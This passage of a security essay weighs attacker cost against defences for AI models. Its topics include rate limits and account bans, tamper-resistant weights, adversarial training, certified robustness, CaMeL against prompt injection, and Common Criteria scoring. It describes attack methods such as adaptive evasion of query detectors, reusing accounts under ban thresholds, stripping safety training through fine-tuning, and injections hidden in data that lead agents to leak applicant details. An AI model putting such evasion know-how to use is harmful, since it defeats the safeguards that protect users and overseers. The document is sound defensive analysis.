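Finally, the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to their future frequency once costs have fallen. The detailed evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues dates from 2022 or earlier, before companies widely gave language models access to mail and files, and before AI agents could develop attacks for tens or hundreds of dollars. If low concern in those years reflected limited access to models, as *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* suggests, the estimates from that time don't apply to an assistant that reads any web page or message it receives. The 2026 catalogue is more relevant, and its low count of harmful prompt injections is mildly reassuring. But attackers may take time to adopt a method after it becomes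 cheap, so the count could still rise.

Because of these problems, the observed record is compatible with quite different levels of risk, although they don't prove that advanced attacks are common. An operator can narrow the range by checking random samples of inputs, including those the model accepted with confidence, and by testing how well its own monitoring detects skilled attacks.

### The case for following observed attacks

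Defenders can't prepare for every attack, so they have to decide what to spend money on. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos asked why a company should give priority to misleading inputs when its detectors already miss many attacks that are more common. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that defenders estimate an attack's likelihood from its cost and benefit to the attacker, multiply that by the damage, and compare the result with the price of a countermeasure. Herley's work on attacks that don't scale supports the same policy for ordinary users.

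This is a strong reply about priorities. If phishing pages with blurred logos are getting past a company's detector today, the company should fix that before it pays for protection against gradient-based attacks. Simple defences also raise the minimum effort for every attacker, and some, such as limits on accounts and automated queries, hinder advanced attackers too. A small firm that spent its whole budget on a robust model and left its training data on an open server would be worse protected than before.

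But a decision to deal with simple attacks first doesn't show that the others are difficult. An operator that hasn't seen an attack can reasonably tell customers it is spending the money elsewhere. To tell them the attack is too hard, the operator needs evidence of what a capable attacker would have to spend.

The policy also works best where damage is limited and the defender can react in time. A mail provider can let a new kind of spam through for a week, study it and update the filter. Waiting for the first attack is much harder to justify where a single success could be disastrous. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends acting early against attacks on AI agents, despite the few documented cases, because an agent's autonomy and capabilities could make the damage worse.

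## Defences that raise costs compared with defences that hold when known

An operator who expects attackers to adapt can choose among four kinds of protection. Some measures make attacks slower or more expensive. Developers can also train a model to resist attacks, or build a defence that provably limits what any attacker can do. The fourth kind accepts that someone may fool the model and restricts what a fooled model can do. The table compares them.

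| Defence | What the attacker must lack | Once the defence is public | How fast protection decays | What honest users pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising costs (puzzles, query detection, rate limits, bans, hardened weights) | Time, money, accounts or suitable data | The attacker can plan around it but may still have to pay | As fast as the resource gets cheaper, or at once if someone finds a way round | Delays, identity checks, wrongful bans |
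| Training the model to resist | An attack that the training did not prepare the model for | Little changes if the tests assumed full knowledge; otherwise it often fails | With each better attack | Lower accuracy, higher training costs, refused requests |
| Proofs | The ability to make larger or different changes than the proof covers | Nothing changes | Not at all within the proof's limits | Lower accuracy, much more computation per answer |
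| Restricting what a fooled model can do | A harmful action that the design still permits | Nothing changes for the actions it blocks | When the system gains new tools or connections | Unfinished tasks, requests for approval, more computation |

### Puzzles that slow down copying

To copy a model, an attacker usually needs its answers to thousands of inputs. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making users solve a puzzle before they can read an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for a suffix that makes the hash of the combined string (a fixed-length value computed from it) begin with k zeros in binary. The computer can only try suffixes until one works, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution by computing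 a single hash.

The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the user seems to be learning. The developer trains 50 to 250 extra models on parts of the training data and has them vote on each query. An answer reveals more about the data when these models disagree, which they do more often on unusual inputs. The server adds up what each user has learned and compares the total with what an honest user would have learned from the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle rises exponentially with the difference.

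These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Increase | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 1.2 times | – |
| Copier with pictures of other things | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 174 times | 87.8% |
| Copier with synthetic pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9 times | 87.2% |
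| Copier with pictures of the right kind | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 1.2 times | 91.7% |

Dziedzic and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 100 times more work for attackers and less than twice as much for honest users, but their measurements range from almost no increase to 289 times. The attacker who made the best copy of the model did no more work than an honest user, because the attacker's queries looked like an honest user's. This attack needed unlabelled pictures of the right kind, which are easy to find if the model classifies animals but hard to find if it classifies hospital scans.

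The large increases also start from a very low base. At a hypothetical 5 cents an hour for a computer, 24 hours of puzzles would cost $1.20. An attacker with faster hardware would finish sooner. The operator could make the puzzles harder, but that would also slow down honest users with unusual pictures.

An attacker who knows about the defence can choose queries that reveal little, but his copy is then usually less accurate. He could also spread his queries over several accounts so that no account's total gets very high. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest preventing this by setting the difficulty separately for each query, but they leave testing this to future work.

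A provider can sometimes remove the information that a copying method needs. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovered one layer of some OpenAI models for less than $20. The attack relied on the service revealing the probabilities of possible next words or letting users adjust them, and providers later restricted those features. This stops the method even if the attacker has plenty of money, but honest developers lose the features too.

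### Query detection, rate limits and bans

Operators can also look for users whose queries resemble an attack. PRADA, an early detector of model copying, is based on the assumption that honest queries follow a normal distribution and an attacker's partly synthetic ones do not. According to Dziedzic and colleagues, PRADA fails against attackers who send only natural images.

Detectors of misleading inputs have had similar problems. Blacklight, which looks for near-duplicate queries, stopped most attacks in Eykholt and colleagues' experiment until the attacker made the test images less alike. Feng, Hooda and colleagues automated this sort of adaptation in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). Their attack first sends queries to find the detector's limits, then stays within them. It raised success rates from almost zero to nearly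 100 per cent.

Detection can still be expensive for the attacker if the operator closes accounts. In the earlier example of the automated search against Anthropic's classifiers, the provider flagged half of the 660,000 queries and banned each account after 100 flags, so the attacker used up 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, half the price assumed there, they would cost $16,500, or fifty times the $330 query bill. In general, the accounts cost

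aQf / b,

where a is the price of an account, Q the number of queries, f the share that the provider flags, and b the number of flags that leads to a ban. The result is very sensitive to these assumptions:

| Change to the example | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,300 | $16,500 |
| Accounts cost 50 cents | 3,300 | $1,650 |
| Provider flags one query in 20 | 330 | $1,650 |
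| Ban after 10 flags | 33,000 | $165,000 |

The extra cost comes from detection, and it lasts only while accounts are hard to obtain. If a supplier found a way to open accounts for a cent each, the bill would fall to $33, even though the classifier would be no weaker. An operator who relies on bans therefore has to monitor the price of accounts as well as its detector's quality. Identity checks can raise that price, but honest users must complete them too.

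Rate limits also slow an attacker only if accounts are hard to get. An attacker with a single account that is never banned and is limited to 1,000 queries a day would need 660 days to complete the search. In the example with bans, the provider closes each account after 200 queries, so a daily limit of 1,000 would make no difference.

Bans mainly raise the cost of discovering a jailbreak. Someone who already has a working jailbreak may trigger few flags, since it is designed to avoid the classifier. If the attacker who found it sold it to 1,000 people, the total of $16,830 for queries and accounts would come to less than $17 per buyer. Bans are a better defence against a lone attacker than against a group that shares its results, unless the developer also finds and blocks the jailbreak quickly.

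Honest users can lose their accounts by mistake. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse. A company that sent 10,000 harmless requests a day would collect five flags a day and lose its account after 20 days, when it reached 100 flags. The provider could judge large customers by their rate of flags instead, but an attacker could then mix many harmless queries with his own, as he can with Blacklight.

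### Open-weight models that resist tampering

An operator can't ban anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Removing a model's refusals can be very cheap even when the attacker doesn't have the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company can screen the examples, but other researchers disguised harmful training data well enough to pass the screening.

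Tamper-resistant training is meant to make fine-tuning of this kind much harder. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack that would remove the safeguard and adjusts the model so that the attack fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then found that small changes to the attacker's training setup could defeat such safeguards. A developer who had tested only the original setup would have greatly overestimated how hard the safeguards were to remove.

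Even a defence that reliably raises the cost of an attack may not protect a model for long. Suppose tamper-resistant training raises the cost of removing a safeguard from $20 to $2,000. That might deter most individuals, but one person who pays can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download.

A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI reports early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but considers it unclear how precise and effective the technique can be. In one such study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. An attacker who knows about the filtering still has to find good material and train the model on it at length to restore what is missing. However, the models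 could use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering does less against someone who already has the documents.

A temporary obstacle can still be useful if defenders use the time. A 2025 AISI report describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it. Good safeguards on the most capable models can lengthen this period, but the report put open-weight models only four to eight months behind closed ones. If a poorly protected open-weight model reaches the same capability six months later, safeguards on the closed model may have delayed attackers by about six months, however many hours they take to break.

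### Training a model to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier resist misleading inputs. At each training step, the developer searches for the permitted change to an image that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier to give the correct answer for the altered image. None of this has to stay secret, since researchers normally test such classifiers on the assumption that the attacker has the parameters.

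Results have improved but are still far from complete protection. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a classifier that was right on about 94 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Its accuracy fell to about 74 per cent under a standard set of strong attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacks caused errors on roughly a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise have classified correctly. The 74 per cent is an upper limit on its accuracy under attack, because a better attack could only lower it.

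A classifier trained to resist one kind of change to its inputs may not resist others, such as a rotation or a sticker. This training also lowers accuracy for honest users and is much more expensive for the developer.

Developers have also trained language models to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection, but have tested these defences less carefully. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 20 defences meant to keep models to their rules, including training methods, separate filters and restrictions on agents. Only five had undergone a full adaptive evaluation, seven had a partial one and eight had none. This may explain why so many later failed. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke all three of the trained defences they attacked. Zhou and colleagues also cite Zhan and colleagues, who defeated eight defences against prompt injection, each in over half of their attempts. They conclude that defences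 "have a shelf life" if they depend on a model to recognise harmful requests or hidden instructions.

Like Eykholt and colleagues, Zhang (2026) objects in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that researchers judge defences more strictly than attacks. He counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences in the literature cited by 16 reviews. A learned defence that fails under the stricter standard may still stop most ordinary attempts. But an attacker who can retry needs only one success, so the strict standard is reasonable when a developer claims a system is secure.

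### Defences with proofs

A proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind, including those nobody has invented yet. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for image classifiers. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, most of the possible noisy copies are about as likely to appear as before, so each answer's share can't change much.

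Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than the certified radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer for a noisy copy, and p₂ is the probability of the next most common answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, where each colour value is on a scale from 0 to 1.

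For example, let σ be 0.5, p₁ be 0.99 and p₂ be 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so

R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

If the vote were closer, with p₁ at 0.8 and p₂ at 0.2, R would be only about 0.42. More noise increases R for a given vote, but it usually also makes the vote closer, because the classifier recognises noisier pictures less reliably.

A radius of 1.16 is small. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker could instead change one value from 0 to 1, but not two, because that would be a distance of about 1.41. Most stickers on a stop sign would change the picture far more, so the proof doesn't cover them. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right.

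Cohen and colleagues trained one ImageNet classifier to withstand small changes. It classified 67 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, and for 49 per cent they could also certify that no change of size up to 0.5 would alter the answer. A certified answer takes far more computation than an ordinary one because they estimated the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. The chance of issuing a wrong certificate was 0.1 per cent. Zhang notes that methods with useful guarantees for small models often scale poorly to larger ones.

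Some defences for language models also come with guarantees. An attacker can add a suffix of meaningless characters to a harmful request to get it past a filter. The Erase-and-Check defence removes tokens from the end of the request one at a time and runs the filter on the full request and every shortened version. If the filter would block the request without the suffix, Erase-and-Check is certain to block it with any suffix up to a chosen length. Covering 20 tokens takes 21 checks, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the computation grows with the length covered. The guarantee also doesn't help if the attacker rewrites the whole request as an innocent-looking story that the filter misses.

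A proof about one component may not protect the whole system. Differential privacy, for instance, limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. In the simplest version, including the record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, so if ε is 1, an output with a 1 per cent chance without the record has at most about a 2.7 per cent chance with it. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that other parts of the system, such as filters on the output, can leak information even when the proof about the model is valid. An operator who advertises a proof should therefore state which parts of the system it covers.

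### CaMeL and the limits on a fooled model

It can be easier to restrict what a model does than to ensure that nobody misleads it. If an agent can only read a database, a prompt injection can't make it change or delete records there. In one scenario in *MATRA* (2026), which assesses risks from AI agents, this restriction reduced the risk rating from 6 (high) to 3 (moderate). An agent with several ways to send data out needs a restriction on each. Isolating it from the operating system, for example, doesn't stop it from putting secrets in a message.

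CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, applies this approach to assistants that use email, files and other tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An ordinary assistant reads the notes before deciding what to do, so an instruction hidden in them could change what it does.

In CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes to extract the name and address. An instruction in the notes can't add a step to the program, but it could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The software that runs the program therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the data against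 a policy before each action. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the software can ask for approval.

CaMeL's design can be public because software enforces the order of steps and the policies, so better wording doesn't help an attacker change them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) contrasts it with detectors that catch 99 per cent of known injections. He calls that rate a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent.

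CaMeL has resisted attacks well in tests by other researchers, but it can leave many ordinary tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks and attacks for AI assistants. That version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had earlier described CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an unprotected assistant. The adaptation and the choice of model may partly explain the difference.

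CaMeL also uses more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with no defence. Isolation may add less overhead when applications need little contact with one another. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites IsolateGPT, which runs applications separately and adds less than 30 per cent overhead for most of the queries its developers tested.

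Much of the lost usefulness comes from planning in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed plan may prevent an assistant from completing tasks when circumstances change. Some requests can't work with a fixed plan at all, such as a request to carry out whatever instructions a document contains. The designs by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose paper Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, deliberately give up an agent's ability to take on arbitrary tasks in return for security.

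Users also have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison worries that people who have to approve many actions will start to approve everything. If the assistant asks the user to approve 50 harmless addresses before the attacker's, the user may well approve that one too.

### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent and can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, protected three cooperating agents with CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarised the result, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database couldn't change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the hidden instruction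 and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then developed multi-CaMeL, which passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They ran 949 attacks against each combination of model and defence. All three versions ran without policies on individual actions:

| Language model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
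|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On its own, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried, but they warn that attacks designed for it might succeed. This result depends on their choice of attacks, whereas CaMeL's design prevents attackers from changing an agent's plan, however they word the attack.

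In a separate test of ordinary tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two. Better models may therefore lose less performance under these restrictions, which would be an advantage over defences that weaken as attackers improve.

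Policies on individual actions can be just as important as the fixed plan. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with the policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became much less useful. A more basic problem arose in tests where a user asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The first model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, so an attacker could choose the actions without changing the plan.

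An attacker may also be able to choose between steps that the plan allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner must prepare for many possible screens in advance, and an average plan contains about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of unrestricted leading models.

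Hidden text couldn't add new steps to these plans, but a fake cookie notice could make the model that reads the screen click on an advertisement. The click was permitted because the plan already included a step for closing cookie notices. Policies are also less useful here, because a click at a particular position can have almost any effect. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and using a second model as a check, but they describe any such defence as probabilistic. For this part of the attack, an operator again relies on a model that may make mistakes.

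### When secrecy helps and when it hides a gap

Secrecy can be a useful addition to a defence that would still offer some protection after a leak. In the account-ban example, suppose flags expire after a month. An attacker who knew the limit of 100 could stop using each account after 99 flags and return to it the following month. With 1,000 accounts he would spend $5,000 instead of $16,500, though the search would take a little over three months. Hiding the limit could prevent this saving, at least until he worked out the limit by losing some accounts. If the limit leaked, he would still have to buy accounts and wait, and the provider could change the number within minutes. MELON's design and the pixel order in Taran and colleagues' defence are much harder to replace.

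If a system would have no protection left after a leak, secrecy is hiding the lack of a safeguard. Suppose a bank's assistant has a hidden instruction never to transfer more than $1,000 without approval, but the payment system accepts any amount the assistant sends. An attacker who gets the assistant to ignore the instruction can transfer any amount. If the payment system enforced the limit itself, the bank could publish the rule without weakening it.

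Hidden instructions are also hard to keep secret. According to Zhou and colleagues, simple text queries reliably extract them, even from commercial products. Telling the model to keep them secret doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker can get round that instruction in the same way. Concealing which language model an application uses may not work much better. A tool called LLMmap could distinguish 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy after eight exchanges, which would help an attacker choose a suitable method.

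Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is concealing a good defence or has none. Zhang notes that companies may use protections that never appear in public research. So companies may have a defence against some form of model copying even if a reviewer finds none published, but customers can't assume they do. A company could settle the matter without publishing its design by showing it to independent testers, who would report how often attacks succeed with and without knowledge of the design.

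## How attacker difficulty is used in security ratings and release decisions

People who certify products, rank software flaws or release AI models have to decide which attacks they can tolerate. Some use a points system, and others build a risk model. In June 2026, a company had to make its case to the US government within days. An attack that took an expert months may take the next person an afternoon, so it matters a lot whether the method accounts for changes in difficulty.

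### Points for difficulty in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Evaluators rate each attack by its "attack potential", which measures the effort of creating the attack and carrying it out. Under the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), they add up points for five factors:

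| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
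| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Knowledge is "restricted" if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, and "critical" if only a few individuals have it. Access is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten copies of it, and "difficult" if the attack needs at least a month or at least 100 copies.

Attacks scoring 0 to 9 points are rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The developer chooses which level of attacker the product should resist. If evaluators find a working attack rated at 21 points, the product fails if the developer chose High, but it can pass with the weakness still in it if the developer chose Moderate. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators are not expected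 to test attacks that need more than the assumed attack potential.

The method can show that a protection is weaker than it seems. In one of the Common Criteria examples, a terminal requires a number of four to six digits, forbids repeated digits and simple sequences, and locks for an hour after six wrong guesses. If the user chooses four digits, there are 5,026 possibilities. The count of wrong guesses resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking the terminal. This attack takes about 42 hours on average and scores one point.

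In a hypothetical attack on a machine learning model, a printed pattern on a pair of glasses makes a commercial face-recognition entrance gate mistake the wearer for an employee. An expert needs three months to develop the first pattern, using restricted information about the model and custom software. Someone then publishes a program that produces a working pattern from a photograph of the employee.

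| Factor | Before the tool | Points | After the tool | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months | 10 | An afternoon | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | High | **24** | Basic | **1** |

Before the tool was available, this attack would have made the gate fail only at the highest level. Now the gate fails at every level, although nobody has changed its software. The attack scores only the point for access, because the wearer still has to stand in front of the gate. If the tool still took a proficient user a week, the attack would score 5, which is also Basic.

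The 24 points mostly measure the difficulty of discovering an attack. The methodology assumes that whoever finds an attack ends up with step-by-step instructions for repeating it on another copy of the product, so even without a published tool, the expert's second gate would take far less than three months. The methodology also accounts for freely distributed tools that can replace expertise. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used one such tool for language models, an open-source toolkit in which one model attacks another, to generate hundreds of thousands of attempts against two Anthropic models. Under the Common Criteria, software that anyone can download counts as standard equipment and adds no points.

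The Swedish certification body asks evaluators to search public vulnerability databases again if at least 30 days have passed between their last search and the final version of the evaluation report. This keeps the search up to date until certification, but an attack tool published a month after that would still leave buyers with a much weaker product than the rating suggests.

The points are rough. The Common Criteria describe them as "not mathematically proven" and let evaluators adjust them for different technologies. A layman who works for six months scores 17, more than the 13 for an expert who works for two months, yet a hobbyist may give up very little by spending six months on an attack. The table also leaves out the attacker's motivation, because motivation is hard to infer from the value of what the product protects. The same attack would get the same score on a warehouse gate as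 on a central bank's gate, so the buyer has to judge which level is enough.

### Attack complexity in CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws and helps organisations decide which to repair first. Its attack complexity metric has only two values, low and high. Complexity is high if the attacker has to get round a built-in protection, such as address space layout randomisation, or obtain a secret specific to the target. The metric doesn't measure how much time or training the attacker needs.

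The glasses attack would therefore have the same complexity before and after the tool is published, since the gate's protections are the same. CVSS accounts for the tool in a separate group of threat metrics, whose values can change over time. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the score is lower if it is confirmed that nobody has exploited the flaw and that no exploit code or instructions are public. Publishing the tool would remove this reduction.

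Rating a product's protection separately from the availability of an attack is sensible because the two change for different reasons. But a flaw can get a lower score because no exploit is publicly known, even while a criminal is quietly using a private one. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which flaws to fix first than for deciding which are safe to leave.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

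AI developers increasingly justify a release with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. Once the model can, the developer needs a control case, an argument that safeguards will keep attackers from using its dangerous abilities.

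Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer then proceeds as follows:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what such a novice would ask.
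2. A red team tries to get answers. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent evading safeguards.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. The main testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds this time to their totals whenever they would have been banned.
4. The developer combines the curves into E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards.
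5. A risk model converts the extra time into an estimate of how much harm the assistant would add.

Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice would make per week with an unprotected model. Making r requests then takes r/Q weeks, and safeguards add E(r). Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice ends up with the same chance of success, only later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

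The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful attempt, p(t) the chance that an attempt lasting t weeks succeeds, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The developer subtracts the harm expected if the assistant did not exist, and compares the result with a threshold.

In an example with invented numbers, ten novices a year make an attempt, each sending ten requests a week. Someone who gets 100 answers has a 5 per cent chance of success, and nobody succeeds with fewer. Evading the safeguards for 100 requests takes ten weeks.

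| Situation | Weeks needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected assistant | 10 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Protected assistant | 20 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Protected, but a universal jailbreak is public | About 10 | 40% | 0.20 |

If novices without the assistant would succeed 0.04 times a year, the unprotected assistant adds 0.16 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.01. In this example, the safeguards work by making most novices give up. When someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls almost to zero and the safeguards' benefit disappears, even though the original red-team measurements were correct.

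### Which steps rest on judgement

The red team can measure the extra ten weeks, but not the share of malicious novices who would persist for 20 weeks. If that share were 20 per cent instead of 10, the protected assistant would add 0.06 successes a year, six times as many. Threat experts have to estimate this share, along with the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

Clymer and colleagues' outline also relies on "expert assessment" as evidence that the test requests are representative, that the assistant creates no serious risk by another route, and that the model's assumptions are cautious. Experts also have to adjust the cost of account bans, since a developer can't ask its testers to buy stolen identities. Clymer and colleagues call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose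 them to overstate the risk. Overstating it too much would burden companies with false alarms.

Red-team testers should be better than novices at evading safeguards, earn large sums for succeeding, hold no shares in the company, and have access to anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Even with such testers, a novice may be able to use a jailbreak that someone far more skilled finds after release.

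Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing after release, retrain the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on jailbreaks it has learned of, and buy jailbreaks that a novice could afford. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, mainly because novices need so long to finish an attempt, so a month is fast enough. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, which seems optimistic if it gets a lot of publicity.

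The method also doesn't work well for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. Within its limits, it is considerably better than a total of red-team hours, because the developer has to specify the attacker, say how much delay would be enough and keep checking. The final figure can still look more precise than the estimates behind it.

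### Which attackers developers have in mind

A safety case that covers only novice attackers does not cover a criminal group with $300,000 or a foreign intelligence service. Developers have to decide which attackers their safeguards should stop, and in biology they have often started with novices. In a 2025 system card that Clymer and colleagues quote in part, OpenAI described its models as close to its threshold for high risk, which it tied to helping novices create known biological threats. UK AISI noted that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers.

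For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests to Claude Fable 5 mainly by task. The classifiers are meant to block ransomware and other malicious software for everyone. Until Anthropic has better ways to check who is asking, they are also meant to block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day. They allow debugging and repairing known flaws. Anthropic also wants to block the discovery of new vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, including complex ones that normally only top experts could identify.

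This standard does not specify the attacker's budget or skill. A teenager and a professional gang face the same classifiers, and Anthropic has to make those classifiers strong enough for whichever attackers it wants to stop. Trusted organisations can get Claude Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards. If an attacker gained access through one of these organisations, protection would depend more on account security and monitoring than on how hard the model is to jailbreak.

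### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was for general use. Soon after, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that it was not a real jailbreak.

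A separate finding by researchers at Amazon had larger consequences. They had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government used export controls on 12 June to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded losing access at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time, less than five hours after the order arrived.

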